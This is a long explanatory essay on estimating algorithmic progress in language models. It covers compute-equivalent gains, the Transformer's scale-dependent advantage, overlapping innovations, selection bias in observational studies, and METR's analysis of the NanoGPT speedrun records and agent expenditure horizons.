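| Teaching the model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | Unchanged |
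| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | More than 26 on mathematics problems | 200 times higher |
| Training on human demonstrations and ratings | More than 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | Unchanged |

The last column matters because the gain includes only training compute. Picking the best of 100 answers saves a lot of training compute but makes every later answer take far more compute.

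Individual figures in this study are unreliable, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The 3,900 comes from asking people which answers they preferred, which is exactly what the training had optimised. For each test, the researchers generally kept the highest gain that any pair of models showed, and the inventors of a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does well. Google had also trained its largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and so inflated the gain from step-by-step reasoning. When Davidson and colleagues repeated that calculation with Anthropic's models, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

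A similar problem can make the gain absurdly large. On one mathematics test, fitting a trend line to Google's results gave a gain of 1.2 million, because extra compute hardly helped the unimproved models. Davidson and colleagues often gave no figure for software that lets a language model act on its own, such as by running code or browsing the web. No plain language model can do those tasks with any amount of compute, so the calculation has no baseline, as with the first nuclear bomb.

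### Inferring gains from published models

Rerunning or comparing particular models covers only a few cases, so another approach is to collect the performance, training compute and date of many published models and estimate statistically how much less compute newer models need for the same performance. Erdil and Besiroglu did this with 124 image-recognition models in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They objected that the rate Hernandez and Brown had found depended heavily on using AlexNet's accuracy as the target, which later became easy to reach. An old method may need only a little more compute than a new one to reach an easy target but enormously more to reach a hard one, so progress looks faster when the target is harder.

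One study used a formula to predict a model's accuracy from its compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. If two models used the same compute and data but the later one was more accurate, the study attributed the difference to better algorithms. It found that the compute needed for a given accuracy had halved about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

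Ho and colleagues applied the approach to language models. From about 200 papers and some tests of their own, they gathered scores for 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023. The models were scored on text from Wikipedia or on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text from 1993.

Ho and colleagues then changed the scaling law so that a model published in a later year behaves as if it had more parameters and more text. These "effective" amounts grow by a constant percentage each year, chosen to best fit the 231 scores. In the best fit, effective parameters grow by about 6% a year and effective text grows about 2.5-fold. Because compute is proportional to parameters times text, effective compute grows about 2.6-fold a year, so the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every 8.7 months. When they repeated the fit on many random resamplings of the data, the median halving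 time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The two growth rates are much less certain than their product. Neither rate alone differs significantly from zero, because the data are almost equally consistent with algorithms making better use of parameters and worse use of text, or the reverse. The study therefore shows that algorithms improved quickly, but it gives little evidence about how.

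Its best-known figure is a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. This comes from applying a halving time of 7.8 months, the median of the ten best-fitting versions of the formula, over more than nine years. Over such a long period, a small difference in the halving time makes a large difference in the gain. A halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 11,000-fold over the same years, and the ends of its confidence interval give about 230-fold and about 34-million-fold.

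Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. No pair of models in their data shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. They also found no good evidence that someone using every modern technique could train a tiny model to match a huge one. The data allow a more direct check over shorter periods. The compute required halved every 5.9 months for models about as good as GPT-2, and every 14.9 months for models at the level of Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

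Over the same period, the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a log scale, about 58% of that increase came from using more compute and about 42% from better algorithms.

This kind of study cannot show whether progress came in a few large steps or many small ones, because its formula assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate differed before and after a chosen year. They found a pronounced change only when they split the data at the start of 2017, and they did not consider it strong evidence of a speed-up. They state that the method cannot reliably measure the size of particular innovations and that experiments are better suited to doing so.

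Experiments have so far given much lower totals. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9-fold in tests on small language models. They calculated that at 10<sup>16</sup> operations the gain from better algorithms might be only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up by the same team, estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the model's size and data stay fixed. Part of the gap arises because the statistical studies count anything that improved over time, including training text, as algorithmic progress, while an experiment counts only what the experimenter changed.

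### How much weight the estimates can bear

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter. By then there were several newer estimates. One used Epoch AI's *capabilities index*, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Another, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, drew lines through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

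The table puts the estimates on one scale, the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year.

| Source | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | Rerunning published networks | 1.7 | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | Statistical formula | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Ho and colleagues, language | Statistical formula | 3 | 1.5–64 |
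| Epoch AI's index, language | Statistical formula | 6 | 2–50 |
| MIRI, language | Lines through the most efficient models | 16–60 | 2–200 |
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, language | Experiments at fixed size and data | 1.6 | Not given |

The range for Ho and colleagues is wider than in their original paper because it uses updated data.

Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Ho also wrote that the evidence "looks pretty shoddy" and declined to defend any exact number. A rate of several-fold a year is believable because different methods, with different flaws, all indicate fast progress. It also fits a comparison of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The newer model does far better on a broad test of knowledge with about the same training compute, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

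A trend line fitted to a handful of models can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year. The statistical studies avoid such results but make stronger assumptions. For example, the 2024 study assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could have distorted its estimate of the growth rate, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

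Most estimates also miss progress in what developers do after the main training run, because companies rarely publish how much compute they spend on it. This omission has mattered more since 2024, when companies began training models at length to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

Ho's main doubt is about what the figures measure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so a rate of tenfold a year implies a roughly million-fold gain in efficiency between them. Their designs do not look different enough to explain that. Ho suspects that most of the gain came from better training text. Developers now filter their data carefully and often train on text written by a stronger model. DistilBERT, a smaller model that learned from Google's BERT, kept 97% of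 BERT's ability with 3% of the compute. But the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so the saving is available only to someone who already has the larger model.

If better data explain most of the gain, dividing the total among famous algorithms overstates each one's contribution. Ho's other explanation is that a few innovations save more compute on larger models, so their measured gains grew as companies scaled up, even without new innovations.

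## Why does the same innovation get different compute multipliers?

Published estimates of how much training compute the Transformer saves range from about 7-fold to about 350-fold. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and keep a running summary. A Transformer compares each token directly with the ones before it and can process a whole passage in parallel, which suits modern chips.

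*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) based its estimate on the training compute reported in the paper that introduced the Transformer, which tested it on translation. By those figures, the best earlier system took 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations and the basic Transformer 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, a gain of about 23. A larger Transformer used 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations to do roughly as well as a system that had needed 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, a gain of about 52. Sanderson and colleagues settled on a range of 20 to 50. However, the upper figure compares the Transformer with an ensemble of convolutional networks, an older design, rather than with an LSTM, and an ensemble's total includes the operations used to train all its members.

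Hernandez and Brown compared the Transformer with Seq2Seq, a translation model from 2014, and found a compute multiplier of 61. Ho and colleagues quote that result, and Gundlach and colleagues mistakenly credit them with it, as an estimate of 60. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They divided their published models into 103 Transformers and 127 others, and fitted a formula that lowers every Transformer's reducible loss by the same percentage. The best fit was 4.6%. Because their scaling curve is very flat, achieving that reduction without the Transformer would take about seven times the compute.

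Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs themselves. In their smallest comparison, at the performance level a Transformer reaches with about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, the gain was 7.9. They then extrapolated to the compute budgets of notable models in 2017 and 2023.

| Estimate | What the Transformer replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | All other designs among 230 published models | 7.2 |
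| Gundlach and colleagues, small experiment | LSTM | 7.9 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Earlier translation systems | 20–50 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Seq2Seq | 61 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 compute | LSTM | About 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 compute | LSTM | 352 |

The choice of older system explains some of the spread, but not the differences among Gundlach's three figures, which all use the LSTM as the baseline.

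### Gains that grow with compute

An innovation is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the amount of compute, as it does whenever the new method's error falls faster than the old one's as compute grows. Suppose reducible error falls as compute to the power −0.08 for the old method and −0.10 for the new one, and the two are equally good at some starting budget. The table gives compute in multiples of that budget.

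| Old method's compute | Reducible error, relative to the start | New method's compute for the same error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.40 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 0.16 | 10<sup>8</sup> | 100 |

Since 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.8, the new method needs only C<sup>0.8</sup> compute where the old one needs C. The gain is C<sup>0.2</sup>, so it grows tenfold for every 100,000-fold rise in the old method's compute. (For the same rise in the new method's compute, it grows about 18-fold.) Because the gain changes while the new method stays the same throughout the table, Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute rather than a single number.

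To find the real slopes, they trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, tuning the learning rate of each with equal effort. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best results at each budget above 10<sup>16</sup> operations. The LSTM's curve was shallower, so the Transformer's compute advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. Transformers with and without the main design changes made since 2017 had nearly the same slope, so those changes seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

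The extrapolation to 2023 is much less secure. The largest Transformer runs used roughly 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, while notable models in 2023 used about 10<sup>22</sup>, more than 50,000 times as many. Over that range, a small error in the curve's slope matters a lot. If the old method's exponent in the example above were −0.09 instead of −0.08, a 100,000-fold rise in compute would increase the gain about threefold instead of tenfold. The first version of the paper put the Transformer's gain at 725 for 2023, and the revised version, which included larger LSTMs, put it at 352. The translation results give some independent support to the 2017 figure of 77, because they are of a similar size. A similar check for 2023 would require training an LSTM with an enormous amount of compute, which no company has much reason to do.

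Gains can also depend on scale when the slopes are the same. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published the Kaplan scaling law, which put too much of any extra compute into a bigger model and too little into more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results near the budgets OpenAI had tested but diverge at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction was worth a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. A 2026 blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake lasted so long because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

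Gundlach and colleagues may have missed some scale dependence. They count mixture-of-experts, a design in which only a few of many specialised sub-networks process each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, cites two higher estimates in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, one of 7-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and another of 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup>. The gain rises with compute in both estimates, but at different rates, since the larger gain is at the smaller budget. Other gains may shrink with compute. One study that Forethought cites found that filtering out weak training text helps at small budgets but does harm at very large ones.

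Sanderson and colleagues tested several changes on small GPT-2-like models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps. They calculated the gains using the number of training steps instead of the number of operations.

| Change | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
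| Multi-query attention (parts of the network share stored data to save memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention (a faster implementation of the same calculation) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps the numbers inside the network stable) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding (a way of representing word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary encoding together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

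They classify the two attention changes at the top of the table as dependent on compute and the others as independent of it. The table only partly supports this, because the combined gain from the supposedly independent changes nearly halved when the model roughly doubled in size. The 3.5-fold figure that Josephson reported therefore applies to the smaller model, and the paper gives a smaller size for that model than the 165 million parameters in Josephson's article. The runs also stopped short of the roughly 600,000 steps that a full-size model of this type needs, so some gains may reflect only faster learning at the start. Sparse attention's score of 0.96 is also doubtful, because the larger model reached a lower loss with it than without it (3.42 against 3.54), which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

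Because the gain from an idea depends on scale, it is a poor guide to how hard the idea was to find. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. A clumsy first version might then be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but anyone who tested it would still notice. A late discovery therefore gets a larger multiplier than an early one, although it is probably easier to make. Conversely, a researcher with little compute may run small experiments that show no benefit from an idea that would be very valuable at scale.

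### The reference algorithm and the target

When an innovation's gain grows with compute, progress can appear even if the design hasn't changed. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, each trained with more compute than the one before. Measured against LSTMs, the gain grows by 63% a year. Measured against dense Transformers, in which the whole network processes every token, the gain stays at 2, so its growth is 0% a year. Both calculations are correct, because LSTMs fall further behind the mixture-of-experts models as compute increases, while dense Transformers do not.

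*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this effect, which Anson Ho also suspects, is mostly responsible for the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found. The compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the Transformer's growing advantage could be mistaken for a series of new algorithms. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of better algorithms and greater scale are hard to separate because the two arrived together.

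Forethought used the first version of the Gundlach paper to estimate how much difference this makes. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute rose, a halving time of about 7 months. If compute had stayed fixed at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, efficiency would have improved 155-fold, a halving time of about 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer. These estimates are rough because the revised paper has lower figures, but the slowdown after the Transformer would remain.

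The difference matters most for forecasts of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two models. In the usual one, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. An extreme alternative is min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000 in both models. Raising A again to 1,000 raises capability to 100,000 in the first model but leaves it at 10,000 in the second. Researchers who fit the first model to years of fast compute growth could therefore badly overestimate progress once that growth stopped. The paper says Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That is too strong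 for a result that depends on a long extrapolation, though the direction is probably right.

The multiplier also depends on the performance target, which is why Erdil and Besiroglu objected to using AlexNet's accuracy as the target. In their data on image classifiers, the compute required halved every 7.7 months for an accuracy target of 60%, every 6.7 months for 80% and every 0.67 months for 88%. The last rate would be a gain of about 250,000-fold a year.

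### Gains that overlap

To measure individual innovations, Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older alternative. They retuned the learning rate for each version and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain |
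|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | The 2017 encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | The 2017 schedule | Under 1.05 |

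They then built a "Retro" Transformer by undoing four of these choices together: the normalisation, the word-order encoding, the function inside each layer and the learning-rate schedule. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one, compared with the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. When they included the step from the LSTM, they got the 7.9-fold gain, again below the 21.7-fold prediction.

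Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with a car. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might perform worse than an actual Model T, because the other parts no longer fit. That experiment would give the modern engine too much credit. Suppose a recipe with two new components, A and B, is 3 times as efficient as the old recipe, and a recipe with only one of them is 1.5 times as efficient. Removing either component from the new recipe halves its efficiency, so each seems to be worth a factor of 2. Adding either one to the old recipe gives a factor of only 1.5. Multiplying the two removal figures gives 4, and multiplying the two addition figures gives 2.25, but the true total is 3.

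One solution is to average the logarithm of a component's gain over every order in which researchers could have added the components. In the example, this gives each component a factor of about 1.73, and the two factors multiply to 3. The averages are called Shapley values, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Ho and colleagues used a version of this method to divide progress between compute and algorithms, and attributed 60% to 95% of it to greater scale. Shapley values always add up to the logarithm of the total gain, but they require testing many combinations of components, and most of the orders they average over never happened.

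The size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs, the modern Transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the Retro version and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The 2.7 is much closer than 1.33 to the 3.55 predicted for the four changes. The gains measured by Sanderson and colleagues hardly overlapped. On the smaller model, multiplying the three separate gains predicts 3.65, and the measured total was 3.48.

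### How well did the researchers tune the old method?

A new method looks better than it is if the old one is trained with badly chosen hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. Gundlach and colleagues first trained an LSTM with the recommended amount of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. Their dataset was too large for memorisation to be a danger, and removing the dropout lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. After subtracting the irreducible loss of 1.9, that is a 13% cut in error. With the −0.08 exponent from the earlier example, achieving the same cut by adding compute would take almost six times as much. One setting could therefore have nearly as large an effect as the Transformer's whole measured advantage in the smallest experiments.

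Gundlach and colleagues excluded the dropout from their main comparison, but they could have missed other improvements. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Their Transformer results agree well with earlier studies, so any error is probably in the LSTM results and exaggerates the gain.

Many researchers thought SGD, the simpler rule for adjusting parameters, was much worse for training Transformers than Adam, the rule on which AdamW is based. Then a 2025 study found settings that left only a small gap. Gundlach and colleagues used the study's recommended settings and still measured a 1.67-fold difference, and they found it nearly impossible to scale up SGD when the model processed more than 128 text samples at a time. The gain from switching to Adam therefore depends partly on how much effort has gone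 into making SGD work.

### Better text or better methods?

Most of these experiments keep the training text fixed. In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that also varied the text, which tests Anson Ho's suspicion that better data explains much of what others call algorithmic progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took a published model recipe (the network design and training settings) and a public collection of text. The 2019 pair was GPT-2 and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 pair was OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that its makers had filtered to keep the most useful pages. The researchers trained combinations of recipes and texts in runs of 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

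At the largest budget, newer text brought a gain of 12.0 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. The researchers could not use the loss to compare models, because a model is best at predicting the kind of text it learned from. Instead they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions in English.

That choice affects the result because the newer collections favour clear, informative web pages, which contain the kind of knowledge such questions test. A 2020 collection called the Pile, which includes medical papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, did worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText, but it might well have done better on a test of programming. The 12.0 therefore measures how much the text improved for answering such questions, not for everything a language model does. Scores on these tests are also noisier than the loss, and the researchers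 had to extrapolate to get the gain for the Pile.

The gains from text and recipes overlapped. The researchers describe them as mostly independent, because a model that adds a fixed effect for each text to one for each recipe explained 88% of the variation in test scores. The fit is much worse in units of compute. When both changed together, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to about 44-fold.

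Scale could also change the ranking. Large models may have enough capacity to learn from weaker text, which would shrink the data gain, while some newer recipes contain features meant for larger models or longer passages. The result is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes in small training runs, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of the largest ones.

### Innovations that save no operations

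FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention, but in chunks that fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the chip spends less time moving data. Its compute-equivalent gain is about 1, because the number of operations hardly changes. Yet in tests by Sanderson and colleagues, it cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 for the larger one. Multi-query attention also has a training gain of about 1. Its benefit comes when the model generates text, which its inventor measured as 12 times faster.

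Other innovations make larger training runs possible, such as methods for splitting a model across thousands of chips and many ways of keeping the numbers inside a very large network from growing out of control. If a training run would crash without the method, the gain is undefined, as it was for AlexNet. If the method is tested on a small model that would have trained anyway, the gain is close to 1. Neither result reflects the method's main value, which is making larger runs possible.

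Measuring cost or time instead of operations can lead to double counting. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers the figure to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. Counting this recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and also counting the additional chips, would count part of the progress twice.

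The post also compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a recent program that trains a model to match GPT-2's score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training the nanochat model costs about $73, roughly 600 times less. By the post's rough guess, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. If that is right, counting operations would measure only the gains from learning algorithms and data, a factor of about 40.

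### Selection bias in the historical record

Studies of published models include large training runs and real improvements in data, which small experiments usually leave out. But the developers of those models chose their own budgets, which can distort the estimates. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can happen with the formula of Ho and colleagues, which treats all developers' algorithms as equally good. If some developers had better algorithms, and this affected how much text they trained on, the formula would misjudge how much of the progress came from text and how much from algorithms.

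Suppose developers with better algorithms trained on less text, because they could beat their rivals without using more. Models trained on little text would then perform surprisingly well, so additional text would seem to help little. The formula divides the yearly improvement by the effect of additional text to get the rate of algorithmic progress, so it would overestimate that rate. If the developers with the best algorithms also used the most text, the formula would overestimate the effect of text and underestimate algorithmic progress.

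Whitfill checked this by simulation, using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The formula gave 93% a year when the correlation between hidden algorithm quality and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. These results depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, so they show only that the error could be large.

Some evidence suggests that selection led to overestimates. In experiments with fixed algorithms, the part of the loss that depends on text is proportional to the amount of text raised to the power of about −0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit gave an exponent of about −0.04, and this gap is the source of Whitfill's ninefold figure. If selection caused all of it, the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Ho and colleagues found in effective text would be about 11%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the results could differ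 for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign algorithms or compute at random, or studying historical cases in which something unrelated to algorithm quality, such as a sudden chip shortage, changed a developer's compute budget. Experiments remove the selection bias, but few researchers can afford them at the scales where the Transformer's advantage seems largest.

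## What does a full record of small improvements show?

Every contestant in the NanoGPT speedrun uses the same hardware, which removes one source of the selection bias in published models. The speedrun also has a dated public record of every successful step, which most AI research lacks.

### The rules of the contest

In early 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a program that trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In May 2024 that became the time to beat in a contest. Contestants must use the same kind and number of chips, train on text from the same web collection and reach a loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) on text the model has not seen. They may change almost everything else, including the network's design, the rule for adjusting its parameters and the code that runs on the chips. Each new record builds on the code of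 the last.

Supposedly identical machines differ slightly in speed, so an entrant reruns the old record on their own machine and reports the difference. In one case the official time was 86.10 seconds, but the entrant's machine took 86.74 seconds with the old code and 86.22 with the new, so the official time fell by 0.52 seconds. Each improvement is therefore measured on one machine, which gives a cleaner comparison than two published papers do.

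By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut training to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Nearly all of it came from doing less arithmetic. Rough estimates of the operations used for each record fall almost in proportion to the training times, leaving a factor of only about 1.1 for code that does the same arithmetic faster. That factor is probably too low. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025, and the speedups from those up to March 2026 whose descriptions mention only faster code multiply to nearly 1.2. But even a factor of 1.5 would be only 12% of the total speedup on a log scale, so the time saved in this contest is a reasonable proxy for the compute saved.

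### Shallow ideas and deep ones

In April 2026 METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, rated each of the 77 records for depth, meaning how non-obvious the idea was. It did this with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Depth | What METR meant by it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Using a library in a simple way or adjusting settings | Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training |
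| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the amount of text per training step in three phases |
| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected use of one from another area | Storing extra information for pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| Breakthrough | New research that others widely adopt | Muon, a rule for adjusting the parameters |

Shallow and moderate changes together produced 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup, or 89% of it on a log scale. Many of these changes would probably not have appeared in the patent record, although an examiner might well have approved some of the moderate ones.

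Muon is a deeper idea than FlexAttention, but it sped up training less. After each batch of text, training computes a change to every matrix of parameters, and these changes tend to point mostly in a few directions. Muon rescales them so that all directions count about equally, using a short series of matrix multiplications that chips can do quickly. It cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Record 12 cut it by 30%, from 7.2 minutes to about 5, mainly by adopting FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for controlling which earlier tokens the model uses when it processes each token. On a log scale, Muon accounts for 7% of the 31-fold speedup and record 12 for 10%.

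METR gives FlexAttention as an example of a relatively shallow contribution because the difficult work of building the tool had already been done. The contest credits the whole gain to the person who added it. Muon has had much larger consequences elsewhere, since developers adopted it for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the contest's model.

The top grade therefore depends on adoption as well as originality, so a recent idea can't receive it. In January 2026 one contestant introduced paired head attention, a new way for a network to combine information from earlier tokens. METR knew of no clear precedent for it, but nobody outside the contest had had time to adopt it.

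METR also rated where each idea came from. Ideas that contestants applied directly from a paper or library brought a 6.7-fold speedup, existing ideas they changed substantially brought 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented in the contest brought 1.6-fold. Inventions account for about a seventh of the progress on a log scale. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later records.

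Contestants had cut the time to about three minutes by January 2025, mostly by applying techniques that researchers elsewhere already knew. That period accounts for roughly four fifths of the progress to March 2026 (again on a log scale). The early records therefore partly reflect how far behind the starting program was, and the later records are better evidence of how unevenly new ideas arrive.

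The ratings also rely on a language model that read the finished code, so hindsight bias could have made the 89% somewhat too high.

### Hours of work for each 1%

In July 2026 METR estimated how much human effort the records had taken. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026 and asked about six of those records in detail. The last column divides their hours by the gains.

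| Change | Cut in training time | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting each token see the one before it | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| A more accurate method for one step of Muon | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| A cautious way of shrinking parameters during training | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| Changing the amount of text per step in phases | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
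| Paired head attention | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |

The six records in the table took 142 hours in total and cut the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. For the other records, METR had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussions and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed. These estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. Because the model's estimates for the six records in the table were too low, METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, METR rounds this to $2,500 per 1%. The uncertainty in the correction alone gives a range of about 11 to 26 hours per 1%.

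METR's instructions warned the model that a five-line change can represent weeks of work and that the engineer, unlike the model, could not see the answer. The model still estimated that the phased change in the amount of text took about 7 hours, while the contributor reported 40. Warnings about hindsight also failed to work on Mandel's jurors.

The first 19 or so records cost only about $200 per 1% improvement, since others had already developed most of the ideas. After that, the cost per 1% stayed steady while training time fell from about three minutes to a minute and a half. METR had expected the cost to rise as the easy ideas ran out. One contributor explained that the remaining ideas became harder to find, but experience and better tools made the search faster, so the two effects roughly cancelled.

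By the model's estimates, an invented change took about eight times as much work per 1% improvement as an imported one. Some gap is believable because an importer skips the research. But METR had told the model that a change classified as invented probably took substantial time, so the size of the gap partly reflects that instruction. The estimated hours also leave out the work of the outside researchers whose ideas contestants imported. Counting that work would narrow the gap and might reverse it.

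Across all the records, the estimated hours had essentially no relationship to how much time a record saved. This somewhat supports Kuznets's view of single inventions, although noisy estimates would also hide a real relationship.

The record lists only changes that worked, but both contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The inventor of paired head attention tried some 30 ideas in about three days over a Christmas break. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contestant's account of 16 changes from 2025, advises having twenty bad ideas first and learning from them. METR's interviews capture some of this failed work, but not the failures of people who never set a record. METR estimates that all 82 records took about 1,650 hours of work. This excludes about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on thinking and discussion over a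 year, which would raise the total by about 30%.

### The budget at which people overtake agents

METR wanted a price for human effort so that it could compare people with AI agents. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. If people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and an agent achieves 1.3% with $3,300, its horizon is $3,300. The agent gets more for each dollar than a person would on smaller budgets but less on larger ones, because agents find the easy gains quickly and then slow down.

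METR gave each agent up to $10,000, including the cost of chips. The agents started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked agents to reproduce known records from hints. In earlier runs from a five-minute record, METR had noticed one model applying later improvements from memory. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached a horizon of $3,300 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached $2,300. The apparent progress of the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their programs, so their horizons were zero. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to accept but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

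These horizons depend heavily on the human price. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. Agents have also improved since then. In August 2026, the best of 153 runs in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* closed 82% of the gap to the human record on the contest's separate track for rules that adjust parameters.

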